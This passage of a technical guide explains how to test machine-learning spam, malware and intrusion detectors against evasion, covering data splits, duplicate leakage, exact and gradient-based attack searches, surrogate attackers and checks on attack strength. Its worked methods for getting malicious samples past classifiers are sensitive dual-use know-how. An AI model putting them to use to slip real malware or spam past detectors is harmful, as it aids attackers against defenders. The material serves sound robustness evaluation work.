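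A single split date may happen to give an unusually good result. In *AndroTruth*, the accuracy of one malware family classifier was 11.5% when the test period began after 2020 and 29.9% when it began after 2022, although the later split also gave it more training data. Computing the degradation curve for several split dates is therefore safer. Within each period, the legitimate and malicious samples should also come from the same dates, as they do in the Windows protocol. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old files from new ones.

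### Copies on both sides of the split

If a test sample also appears in the training data, the classifier can label it correctly by memorizing it. Removing identical files doesn't always solve the problem, because different files can produce the same input to the classifier. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives the example of two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate and version number. Their program code is identical, so a classifier that takes an image of the code as input receives the same image for both.

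Larson and Leach examined ten collections of such images. In the worst case, 50.6% of the test images had an exact or near-exact copy in the training set. They retrained classifiers on seven of the collections after removing copies and keeping related images on the same side of the split. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of them and did not drop significantly on the other two. The loss did not come from having less training data, since adding more copies to a training set did not make the classifiers more accurate.

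The effect of duplicates depends on how the classifier represents a file. For one collection of Windows malware, Larson and Leach had both images and ordinary feature vectors of the same programs. They found that 19.7% of the images had a near-copy, and removing the copies lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. Only 2.2% of the feature vectors had one, and removing those did not lower accuracy. They also cite an earlier study of Android feature vectors in which removing duplicates made little difference. Duplicates may therefore matter less for the feature vectors used in most tests of this kind, but checking takes little effort, and the tester should look for copies among the vectors rather than the files.

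These experiments did not include evasion attacks. Copies would probably also distort the rest of a degradation curve, at least for classifiers that fit their training samples closely, because an attacker may have to change more features to move away from a malicious sample that the classifier has memorised. Near-copies are a particular risk in network data, where one intrusion can produce many almost identical records, so the tester should put all the records from an intrusion in the same set.

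### Choices that the test data must not influence

Choosing features is part of training, so the tester should do it without looking at the test data. Biggio and colleagues took their spam vocabulary only from the training emails. In their PDF tests, they split the files into training and test sets in five different ways and extracted a new list of about 100 keywords from each training set.

Building the feature vocabulary from the training set alone matters most when new features appear all the time. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. An app's features were text strings, such as the permissions it requests, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the 2021 apps. If the vocabulary had included them, the detectors would have had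 features for strings that nobody had seen at training time.

Mistakenly adding words from the test emails to a spam filter's vocabulary can make attacks look harder than they are. If "che4p" occurs only in the test emails and is added this way, misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" changes two features instead of one, so an attacker limited to one change (k = 1) can no longer do it.

The same rule applies to the threshold and every other setting. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls using test data to make these choices data snooping, because it gives the detector information that would not exist before deployment. The Windows protocol sets its threshold on the last weeks of the training period. A threshold chosen this way may not produce exactly the intended false positive rate on later data. In the intrusion study with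 the three detectors, the neural network's false positive rate was 1.0% with a random split and 1.6% with a split by time, an increase the tester wants to know about.

If a designer tests eight filters and picks the one with the best degradation curve, that curve will probably slightly overstate how well the filter withstands attack. A fair estimate requires a further set of samples that were not used to choose the filter.

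An attacker with limited knowledge also needs data to train a surrogate classifier. In the PDF tests, Biggio and colleagues trained the surrogate on 100 of the 500 test files, so its training data included some of the files that the attacker then changed. This is reasonable if the attacker has a fixed collection of malware. To find out how well the attack works on new files, the tester should train the surrogate on a third set of data, separate from the training and testing sets.

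### Small pools and attacks made one at a time

Drawing with replacement can produce a data set of any size, but it doesn't add distinct samples. An attack that always changes a given email in the same way can produce no more distinct attack samples than there are malicious emails. In the intrusion experiment, the 20,000 attack samples in the largest training set were copies of 205 vectors, each appearing about 98 times on average. The biometric test set had more than 50,000 impostor pairs, but only about 103 genuine users whose scores could serve as fakes. A tester should therefore report the number of distinct attack samples as well as the total.

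A pool can also contain fewer distinct changes than its size suggests. Herzog and colleagues simulated attackers who add pieces of code from harmless apps to malware, using a collection of 33,280 pieces. Many pieces had the same effect on the features, so there were only 3,143 distinct changes for detectors with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings. If an attack makes random changes to each sample, the tester may not need a fixed pool and can generate a new attack sample whenever step 5 of the algorithm requires one.

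For some attacks on training data, the tester cannot make a pool of attack samples in advance, because the best one to add next depends on what is already in the training set. The tester then has to reorder the algorithm's steps. The reordered algorithm first draws the class and attack status of all n samples, then fills in the feature vectors of the unattacked samples, and finally computes the attack samples one at a time, each based on those already added. This is slower, since the tester may have to retrain the classifier after every addition.

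Evasion attacks do not have this complication, because changing one test sample has no effect on the classifier or on the other samples. But these attacks depend on the classifier, so a tester comparing eight filters needs eight sets of attack samples for each value of k, all made from the same original emails.

### Attacking again after retraining

Designers often add simulated attack samples to the training data to try to make a classifier more secure. Biggio and colleagues suggest this in a 2014 article and mention encouraging early results. The added samples should be made from malicious samples in the training set, because altered copies of test emails would bring back the problem of duplicates.

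After retraining, the tester must compute the test attacks again, because the old ones exploited the old classifier's weights. In the earlier example, filter A had a detection rate of 33% at k = 1, and the email with "pills" and "offer" got through because the attacker had added "thesis". Suppose retraining changes the weight of "thesis" from −1.6 to 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The email with the added "thesis" then scores 1.3, so the filter catches it, and the detection rate on the old attack samples rises from 33% to 67%. But an attacker who knows the new weights can hide "pills" instead, which lowers the score to −0.2, so the email gets through again and the detection rate against new attacks is still 33%.

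Herzog and colleagues took this into account in their Android tests. Every month, each detector selected 400 new apps for an analyst to label, mostly those it classified with the least confidence, and was then updated with them. In one set of tests, the attacked apps never entered this process. In another, the attacker changed every malicious app, and the changed versions could be among the 400. In both sets, the attacker targeted the current version of the detector and had full knowledge of it.

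The effect of learning from attack samples depended on the detector. Without it, the attack succeeded every time against both DREBIN, a linear classifier, and DRMD, a detector based on reinforcement learning. With it, the attack still succeeded every time against DREBIN but only 26% of the time against DRMD. These rates count only malware that the detector would have caught without the attack, and the two tests combine the months in slightly different ways. However, DRMD's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 43.6% in normal use to 32.3% when it was learning from attacked apps.

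An attacker may also try to keep its samples out of the training data. In another test, the attacker kept changing each app until the detector misclassified it with too much confidence to refer it to the analyst. The attack's success rate fell slightly, to 21%, against DRMD, but rose from 83% to 91% against another detector, HCC. When a classifier keeps learning after deployment, the description of the attacker should therefore specify whether the attacker tries to influence which samples the classifier learns from.

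## Finding the most damaging changes within the budget

The tester must find the changes a well-informed attacker would make to each malicious test sample. For a sample x and a budget k, these changes produce the permitted vector x′ that has the lowest score g(x′) while differing from x in at most k features. For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, finding the exact solution takes little more than sorting a list. Exact solutions also exist for classifiers made of decision trees, but finding them can take a very long time. For neural networks, testers mostly rely on searches that can miss the best attack. If a search misses it, the measured detection rate will be too high.

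### Linear classifiers

When the score is a weighted sum and every xᵢ is 0 or 1, flipping feature i changes the score by

Δᵢ = wᵢ(1 − 2xᵢ)

Flipping feature i changes the score by Δᵢ, which is −wᵢ if the attacker hides a word that was present and wᵢ if the attacker adds a word that was absent. Because Δᵢ does not depend on any other feature, flipping all the features in a set S gives a new score of g(x) plus the sum of Δᵢ over S.

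Only flips with a negative Δᵢ help the attacker. These are hiding a word with a positive weight and adding a word with a negative weight, and each lowers the score by |wᵢ|. The solution that Biggio and colleagues give in their 2014 article follows directly:

1. Sort the features by the absolute value of their weights, largest first.
2. Go down the list. If a feature is 1 and its weight is positive, set it to 0. If it is 0 and its weight is negative, set it to 1. Otherwise leave it alone.
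3. Stop after k changes or at the end of the list.

No other choice of k or fewer flips gives a lower score, because any other set can be turned into the one the procedure picks, apart from ties, by repeating three changes that never raise the score. If the set contains a flip that doesn't lower the score, that flip can be removed. If the set has fewer than k flips and omits one that would lower the score, that flip can be added. If the set contains a flip that lowers the score less than one it omits, the two can be swapped without using more budget.

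The tester sorts the weights once, after training, and then goes down the same list for every sample. The changes for k = 5 include those for k = 4, so a single pass gives the lowest score at every budget.

Two published versions of this procedure appear to contain mistakes, so testers should check before copying either one. In the 2010 article by Biggio and colleagues, the pseudocode continues while the number of changes made is less than or equal to the budget, k. It can therefore make one change too many, and it changes a feature even when k = 0. The condition should be "less than". The article's results at k = 0 match those without an attack, so the mistake may be only in the printed pseudocode. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) describes the same attack, but if a word is present and has a positive weight, the printed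 rule sets its feature to 1, the value it already has.

### Four messages worked through

For example, a filter might use eight words with weights 3, 2, 1.5, 1, −1, −1.5, −2 and −0.5, and a constant w₀ of −1. In descending order of absolute weight, the words are 1, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5 and 8, with ties between 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5.

Message P, 11100000, contains the first three words and scores 3 + 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 5.5. The attacker hides word 1, which lowers the score to 2.5, then hides word 2 (0.5) and adds word 7 (−1.5). The message gets through after these three changes. Message R, 10000010, contains words 1 and 7 and scores exactly 0, which still counts as malicious. Hiding word 1 is enough to get it through. If the budget allows more changes, the attacker skips word 2, because it has a positive weight and is already absent, and word 7, because it has a negative weight and is already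 present. An attacker who simply flipped the features with the largest absolute weights would flip both words and raise the score.

| Message | Score at k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Minimum evasion count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 11100000 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Q: 01010000 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3.5 | 2 |
| R: 10000010 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 | −5.5 | 1 |
| S: 11110000 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
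| **Detection rate** | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% | |

With the stopping condition printed in 2010, every message would get one extra change. The detection rate would be 75% at k = 0, 50% at k = 1 and 0% at k = 2, which would make the filter look weaker than it is.

The constant w₀ doesn't affect which changes the attacker chooses, so an attacker who uses the whole budget produces the same attack samples at every threshold. The tester can make these samples once for each k and then measure detection at any number of thresholds. The detection rate still depends on the threshold. If w₀ were −1.1 instead of −1, the filter would miss R without any attack and Q after one change, and the detection rates would be 75%, 50%, 50% and 0%. An attacker who stops as soon as a message gets through makes different changes at different thresholds.

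Now suppose the attacker can add words but not hide them. Rota Bulò and colleagues impose this rule in their tests on PDF malware by requiring every feature of x′ to be at least as large as in x. The procedure still works if it skips the forbidden flips. Adding all four words with negative weights lowers a score by 5, which brings P down to 0.5 and S down to 1.5, so neither evades detection. Q still needs two changes and R needs one. The detection rate is 100%, 75% and 50% at k = 0, 1 and 2, as before, but it stays at 50% for any larger budget. A tester who stopped at k = 2 would therefore see no difference between the two attackers.

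Sorting the changes no longer guarantees the best attack if some use more of the budget than others. The tester then has to find the most damaging combination that fits the budget (the knapsack problem), and the most damaging individual changes may not all fit.

### Changes that interact

The proof for linear classifiers depends on each flip having the same effect whatever else the attacker does. Most other classifiers do not have this property. Suppose a filter uses two words, "quarterly" and "figures", each of which is slightly more common in spam, while the two together are typical of legitimate business mail. Its score is

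g(x) = 1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3x₁x₂

An email with neither word scores 1. Adding either word raises the score to 1.5, so an attacker who ranks changes individually would make none. But adding both words lowers the score to −1, and the email gets through.

The best changes for one budget may also not be part of the best attack for the next. Suppose the filter has a third word that always lowers the score by 0.4. With k = 1, the best attack adds that word, for a score of 0.6. With k = 2, the best attack adds "quarterly" and "figures" instead. An attacker who picks the best single change one at a time stops at 0.6.

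Trying every combination avoids this problem but soon becomes impossible as the number of changed features grows. With 20,000 features, there are about 200 million ways to choose two but about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose five. Testing every pair is feasible for a few samples and a fast classifier.

### Exact search for tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a sample, such as whether a word is present, and each result determines the next test. The sample ends up at a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, adds up the numbers from many trees and compares the total with a threshold. The total changes only in jumps, when a sample moves to another leaf, so it has no slope for a search method to follow.

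Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found exact attacks by writing the problem as a mixed integer linear program. This is a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose software can solve it. The filter with "quarterly" and "figures" can serve as an example, because a single tree can represent it. The tree asks about "quarterly", then about "figures", and has four leaves:

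| Words in the email | Leaf variable | Number at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| neither | a | 1 |
| "quarterly" only | b | 1.5 |
| "figures" only | c | 1.5 |
| both | d | −1 |

The program has a variable for each question (p₁ is 1 if the changed email contains "quarterly", and p₂ is 1 if it contains "figures") and one for each leaf, which is 1 if the email ends up there. For an email that starts with neither word, it reads:

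- minimise p₁ + p₂, the number of words added
- a + b + c + d = 1, so the email reaches only one leaf
- p₁ = b + d, so the leaf agrees with the answer about "quarterly"
- c ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − a and d ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − b, so the leaf agrees with the answer about "figures"
- a + 1.5b + 1.5c − d < 0, so the email gets through

Only leaf d has a negative number, so d must be 1. That forces p₁ and p₂ to be 1 as well, and the minimum evasion count is 2.

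A real ensemble has a set of leaf variables and constraints for every tree, and the trees share the question variables. If a word was present at the start, the objective counts 1 − p instead of p. Numerical features need a few more constraints. If one tree tests whether a value is below 3 and another tests whether it is below 5, a "yes" to the first must imply a "yes" to the second. The objective can also give each feature its own weight, so the same optimization also solves the knapsack problem.

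The same program can find the most damaging attack for a fixed budget. The score and the number of changes are both linear sums, so the tester can minimise the score while limiting the number of changes to k. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the solver can minimise any objective of this linear form. If the solver shows that the program has no solution, this certifies that the sample cannot be changed to evade the classifier under the stated rules.

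The drawback is the running time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any input with a total on the other side of zero, however far it is from the original, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. Suppose a puzzle has 13 conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. Each condition becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and −13 if it fails. The total is 13 if all the conditions hold and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fail. An attacker who can find an input with a positive total whenever one exists can therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

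Ensembles trained on real data may be much easier than these puzzles, and Kantchelian and colleagues report acceptable running times for common models. They save time by using a single variable for questions that are logically the same, and by letting the leaf variables take fractional values, since the other constraints force them to 0 or 1. If a solver runs out of time, it can usually still report the best attack so far and a lower limit on the number of changes needed, which gives the tester a range for the minimum.

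On a handwritten digit task, boosted trees and random forests were consistently the easiest models to evade, as measured by the smallest successful change. They were nevertheless about as accurate as the other models, which included linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a small neural network. Without a common measure such as the smallest change, a comparison like this could reflect differences between the attacks as much as between the models.

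Faster searches give up the guarantee. Kantchelian and colleagues also devised an attack that changes one feature at a time, using a quick method of working out how each possible change would affect the total. It was fast enough to generate more than 11 million attack samples for training a more robust model. (*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* points out that this kind of training, which made the model harder to evade by changing a few features, made it easier to evade under L1 and L2.)

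Changing one feature at a time fails on "quarterly" and "figures". *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes a search over leaves that can avoid this problem. It represents a sample by the list of leaves the sample reaches, one per tree, and at each step it considers lists that differ in one leaf. In the two-word example, going from the leaf for "neither" to the leaf for "both" changes only one leaf, so the search can add both words in one step. The paper's Hamming distance counts differing leaves, not changed features. Changing one leaf may require several feature changes, so the tester has to count those separately against the attacker's budget.

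### Neural networks and other smooth classifiers

A neural network's score changes smoothly, so the tester can compute a gradient instead of searching a short list of leaves. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as that feature moves slightly. This gradient is different for every sample, unlike in a linear classifier, where it is always the list of weights.

Early attacks on yes-or-no features adapted the ranking method by treating the gradient as a temporary list of weights. These greedy attacks, which researchers often call saliency methods, flip the most promising feature, recompute the gradient and repeat. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker tests only the few features with the largest gradients, flipping them one at a time in the direction that helps the attack, and keeps the most effective flip. Each change requires one gradient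 and a few evaluations of the classifier, so the attack takes little computation.

Using gradients to choose which features to flip doesn't guarantee finding the most damaging changes, partly because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, while a flip changes a feature from 0 to 1. The method can also fail when features interact. For example, if an email contains neither "quarterly" nor "figures", the gradient is 0.5 for both words, so the attack adds neither.

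Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by running two searches. The first starts at the malicious sample and moves towards the boundary. The second starts at the closest sample that the classifier labels legitimate and moves towards the malicious one for as long as the modified sample still evades detection. The attacker keeps whichever result is closer to the original malicious sample. If the closest legitimate email contains both "quarterly" and "figures", the second search has already found the attack that the first one misses.

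#### σ-zero

A newer method optimises all the features at once. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, designed it for image classifiers whose features range from 0 to 1. It looks for the change δ that alters the fewest features and still gets the sample misclassified. A plain count of changed features has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature moves. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

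δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Large changes therefore count as almost 1, but the approximation still slopes towards zero. The attack then works as follows:

1. Start with no change and compute two quantities: a loss, which is zero only if the sample is misclassified, and the approximate count divided by the number of features.
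2. Compute the gradient of their sum and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
3. Take a step that lowers the sum, and keep every feature between 0 and 1.
4. Cancel every change smaller than a cut-off, which starts at 0.3. Otherwise the result would contain many tiny changes, each of which counts as a changed feature.
5. Make the next step smaller. Raise the cut-off if the sample now evades, to remove more changes, and lower it if it doesn't.
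6. Repeat, normally 1,000 times, and return the evading sample with the fewest changes.

While the classifier still detects the sample, the loss pushes the sample towards the boundary. Once the sample evades the classifier, the loss and its gradient are zero, so the next steps only reduce the number of changed features. The attacker therefore doesn't have to tune the balance between evading the classifier and changing few features for every sample.

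Each repetition takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so attacking a sample takes about 2,000 passes. Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero on 18 image models and report that it found smaller changes than competing attacks, usually in less time. They also say it succeeded on every image once the budget was large enough.

Like other gradient attacks, it cannot guarantee the smallest change, since finding that is NP-hard. It would fail on the email with neither "quarterly" nor "figures", because both gradients point toward reducing features that are already 0, so the attack never leaves the starting point. The tester can check that any sample the attack finds evades the classifier, but the number of changes in that sample is only an upper limit on the minimum evasion count.

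#### Getting back to ones and zeros

An attack that returns values such as 0.4 doesn't work against a classifier whose features are all 0 or 1, and rounding those values can undo the attack. Message P from the earlier example shows why. To reach the boundary with the smallest L2 change, the attacker moves every helpful feature in proportion to its weight. Word 1 goes from 1 to 0.27, word 2 to 0.52 and word 3 to 0.64, while the four words with negative weights rise from 0 to between 0.12 and 0.48. A slightly larger change gets the message through. Rounding to the nearest whole number then leaves only word 1 changed, and the score goes back up to 2.5.

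*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) proposes a better method, called prioritised rounding. It sorts the features by how far the attack moved them, then flips them one at a time, checking the classifier's decision after each flip. It stops as soon as the sample evades the classifier. For message P, it hides words 1 and 2 and adds word 7, which is the exact solution.

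They compared it with two older methods, rounding at 0.5 and rounding at random (a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with 70% probability). The table gives the share of malicious Android apps that evaded detection when the number of changes was not limited. The "older" columns use the better of the two.

| Detector | L2 attack, older | L2 attack, prioritised | σ-zero, older | σ-zero, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
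| Ordinary neural network | 49% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM, trained on one kind of attack | 26% | 68% | 79% | 86% |
| AT-MaxMA, trained on a mixture of attacks | 37% | 65% | 81% | 93% |
| PAD-SMA, trained on attacks and with a second detector | 8% | 37% | 70% | 80% |

Rounding most weakens the L2 attack (the Carlini–Wagner attack), which makes many small changes. σ-zero is less affected because it already concentrates on a few large ones.

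Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built the rounding into the search. Their attack, σ-binary, uses the same smooth count as σ-zero, but it rounds the current sample at every step and keeps the best vector of ones and zeros so far. Once the search settles, the attack shifts its target score slightly to explore both sides of the boundary, because the best fractional sample may not give the best result after rounding. If the system has a second detector that looks for attack samples, the loss also accounts for that detector. With σ-binary, 95% of the apps got past PAD-SMA, which had seemed to stop 92% of them in the least favourable combination of attack and rounding. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran every gradient attack in the comparison for 10,000 steps, ten times σ-zero's usual number.

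### One budget at a time, or the whole curve at once

σ-zero and the program for trees are minimum-change attacks, which look for the fewest changes that get a sample through. A fixed-budget attack looks for the lowest score within k changes, and the tester normally has to run it again for every k.

A minimum-change attack needs only one run per sample. At each k, the detection rate is the share of malicious samples whose minimum evasion count is greater than k. A sample that the classifier misses without any attack has a count of 0, and a sample for which the search finds no evasion has a count of infinity. The four messages have counts of 3, 2, 1 and 3, so the detection rate is 100% at k = 0 and falls to 75%, 50% and 0% at k = 1, 2 and 3. If the attacker can only add words, the counts are infinity, 2, 1 and infinity. Cinà and colleagues use the same method to get their attack's success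 rate at different budgets from its results.

Plotting a curve from k = 1 to k = 50 this way takes one attack per sample instead of 50. The counts hold for only one threshold, however, because moving the threshold changes which samples get through at each k. To compare several thresholds, a tester needs the lowest score at each k, which a fixed-budget attack provides. For linear classifiers, the sorted list gives both the counts and the lowest scores in one pass.

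If the search isn't exact, the two kinds of attack may also give different results. Suppose a minimum-change attack gets a sample past the classifier with seven changes. This proves that the sample can evade at k = 7 and every larger budget, but not that five changes are too few. A fixed-budget attack at k = 5 searches only within that budget and may succeed. A sensible compromise is to draw the curve from a minimum-change attack, then run fixed-budget attacks at the few most important values of k, on the samples the classifier still catches there. If one of these attacks succeeds, the sample also counts as missed at every larger budget.

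### Attackers who know less

All these attacks assume that the attacker has the classifier. To simulate a less informed attacker, the tester plans the attack using wrong or incomplete information and then measures its effect on the real classifier.

In 2010, Biggio and colleagues simulated attackers with limited knowledge of linear filters by scrambling the sorted list of words. For an attacker who can roughly guess which words matter, they swapped n/2 randomly chosen pairs in a list of n words. If the pairs are independent draws, about 37% of the words stay where they were. For an attacker with no idea which words matter most, they shuffled the whole list. They also suggested limiting the attacker to words that a spammer could plausibly guess.

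In tests on logistic regression filters, an attacker with the correct list needed fewer than 20 changes per email to lower the detection rate, averaged over false positive rates of up to 10%, to 80%. An attacker with a scrambled list needed more than 60 changes.

The four messages show a similar effect. The table gives the detection rate with the correct list and the average rate over all possible orders of a completely shuffled list.

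| List | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Shuffled | 100% | 75% | 57% | 44% |

Message R gets through after any helpful change, so the attacker's ignorance makes no difference. Message S gets through at k = 3 only if the attacker picks words 1, 2 and 7, which is one of 56 possible choices. Since the result depends on the order in which the attacker picks words, a tester should average over many shuffles.

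Even with a shuffled list, the procedure skips every change that would raise the score, so the attacker knows which words count for and against a message but not how much each one matters. A spammer who sometimes adds a word that makes the message look more like spam would do less damage than this attacker.

The other approach is to train a surrogate classifier and attack that. In their spam tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the real filter on 2,500 emails and the surrogate on 500. A surrogate works for any type of classifier, and the attacker's mistakes come from having too little data, as a real spammer's would. Shuffling is quicker, but it is hard to say how many swaps correspond to a given spammer's knowledge.

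A tester attacking a surrogate should use a fixed-budget attack, because a minimum-change attack stops just past the surrogate's boundary and the real boundary may be slightly further on. Suppose the surrogate for the eight-word filter has the right weights but a constant of −2 instead of −1. It gives message P a score of 4.5, and hiding words 1 and 2 lowers this to −0.5. A minimum-change attack stops there, but the real filter scores the changed message 0.5 and catches it. An attacker who uses a full budget of 3 also adds word 7, which gets the message past the real filter.

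For a linear filter with yes-or-no features, a fixed-budget attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's weights and their order by size. The attacker can therefore find the worst-case attack even if the surrogate's weights all have the wrong values, as long as their signs and order are right.

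## Checking that the simulated attack was strong enough

When a simulated attack gets a malicious sample through, the tester can confirm the result by running the classifier on the changed vector and counting the changes. A failed attack proves much less, because the search may have missed a permitted change that would get the sample through, or there may be no such change. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

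A weak search can therefore only overstate worst-case detection. If a sample's true minimum evasion count is m and the attack finds an evasion with d changes, then d is at least m. The measured detection rate at budget k is the share of samples with d > k, which cannot be smaller than the true worst-case rate, the share with m > k. A curve from an inexact attack is thus an upper bound on worst-case detection at every k, and a better search can lower it but never raise it. The exact methods for linear classifiers and tree ensembles give the worst case itself if they are implemented correctly.

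### Checks for any attack

The eight-word filter from the previous section shows that a wrong curve can look plausible. Suppose a programmer forgets to check whether each flip helps the attacker, so the attack flips the k words with the largest absolute weights.

| Detection rate | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Faulty attack | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

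Without the exact curve for comparison, a reader would probably take the faulty curve to show a fairly robust filter. A few simple checks would reveal the error. Most of them come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for neural networks.

The detection curve must not rise with k, because an attacker with a budget of 3 can still make any attack that needs only two changes. This applies to each sample as well as to the average. The faulty attack passes on the average but fails on message R, which scores −3 after one flip, −1 after two and 1 after three, so the filter misses it at k = 1 and k = 2 but catches it at k = 3. The average still doesn't rise, because messages P and S get through at k = 3. A minimum-change attack always passes this check, because the tester computes the whole curve from one count per sample, so the check doesn't measure how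 strong such an attack is.

An attacker who may change any feature, and enough of them, should be able to evade the classifier by turning a malicious sample into a copy of a legitimate one that the classifier accepts. The distance to the nearest such legitimate sample is therefore an upper bound on the minimum number of changes needed, and it is easy to compute. If an attack needs more changes than that, its search has missed a smaller set of changes that works. For example, the faulty attack fails on message R even when it may flip all eight words.

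Restrictions on the attacker can make detection level off above zero even when the simulated attack is strong enough. For example, spammers who can only add words never get P or S past this filter. With a linear filter, the tester can confirm this by making every permitted change that lowers the score. With other classifiers, a plateau that the restrictions don't explain may mean the simulated attack was too weak.

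If the attack is already strong enough, adding steps or starting points should make little difference to how often it succeeds. The guide recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, and plotting the success rate against the number of steps until it levels off. Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but the guide mentions one that needed a million. It also recommends starting from random points near the original sample, and reports that ten or more starting points have worked well.

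With yes-or-no features, a restart can begin by flipping a few features at random. This would help against the earlier filter, where a gradient attack adds neither "quarterly" nor "figures". If a restart begins by adding "quarterly", then adding "figures" lowers the score by 2.5, and the email gets through.

A random attack should not beat the optimised one. Of the 28 ways to flip two of the eight words, 11 get message Q through, so at least one of ten random tries would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the faulty attack doesn't get Q through until k = 7. For the same reason, an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers should not do better than one who has its weights. Comparing the attacks sample by sample is again useful, since an average can hide a few samples that only the random attack gets through. Beating a random attack is only weak evidence of strength, because with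 10,000 features and a budget of five, random flips will rarely hit a useful combination.

The most direct check is exhaustive search on a small case. The eight-word filter has only 256 possible vectors, and a filter retrained on 20 words has about a million, which a computer can search quickly. A tester can also try a gradient attack on a linear classifier, where the sorted list gives the right answer. The guide also suggests building a deliberately weak model to see whether the attack finds the weakness. For a spam filter, that could mean planting a pair of rare words that always gets an email through. An attack that fails on small cases isn't worth using, though one that passes may still fail on the full classifier.

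Passing these checks does not prove that the attack was strong enough. The guide calls its list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of a failing gradient attack, which overlap with these checks, and researchers began to treat those signs as a conclusive test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs miss some cases in which a defence merely hides useful gradients.

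### Indicators from the search itself

The tester can also check the record of a gradient attack's steps for signs that the attack went wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automated this check with six indicators in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. The "loss" in the table is the quantity that the attack is designed to lower.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
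| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | use a smooth stand-in for the faulty component when computing the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the sample | average the loss over many random variations |
| Silent success | the search found an evading sample but returned one that the classifier catches | return the best sample found |
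| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement | take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the sample evades a substitute model but not the real classifier | include every part of the real classifier in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no budget limit | change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a simple programming fault, in four widely used attack libraries. All four returned the last sample of the search even if an earlier one had evaded the classifier, so any defence tested with that code may look stronger than it is.

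Repairing the attacks greatly lowered the measured accuracy of several image classifiers. One defence, an ensemble of networks, had 48% accuracy in its original test, which used only ten attack steps, but 0% when the attack used 100. For k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the loss very jagged, accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still triggered after that repair, so the true accuracy may be even lower. Accuracy also fell from 75% to 3% for Deep Neural Rejection, a defence that four of the same researchers had helped to develop.

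Pintor and colleagues also applied the indicators to Windows and Android malware detectors. MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, had 26% accuracy under attack, but three indicators triggered, so a repaired attack would probably lower its accuracy further. The Android detector was a linear support vector machine, and the attack could only add objects to apps. Its accuracy under attack was 58% with a budget of 5 and 0% with a budget of 25. No indicator triggered, as expected, because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere.

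In the Android test, accuracy was already 0.00 at a budget of 25, so no stronger attack could lower it. The 0.58 at a budget of 5 is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack, and the absence of warnings doesn't show that accuracy can't go lower. Pintor and colleagues say that a more powerful attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers. For this detector, the tester could find the lowest accuracy by sorting the weights and making the permitted additions in that order.

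*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes such indicators as passive hints of a failed evaluation. They also apply only to gradient-based attacks, so they don't help with the searches for tree ensembles. More recent work relies more on stronger attacks and on comparing many of them, but the indicators are still a quick way to find out why a particular search failed.

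### Adapting the attack to the defence

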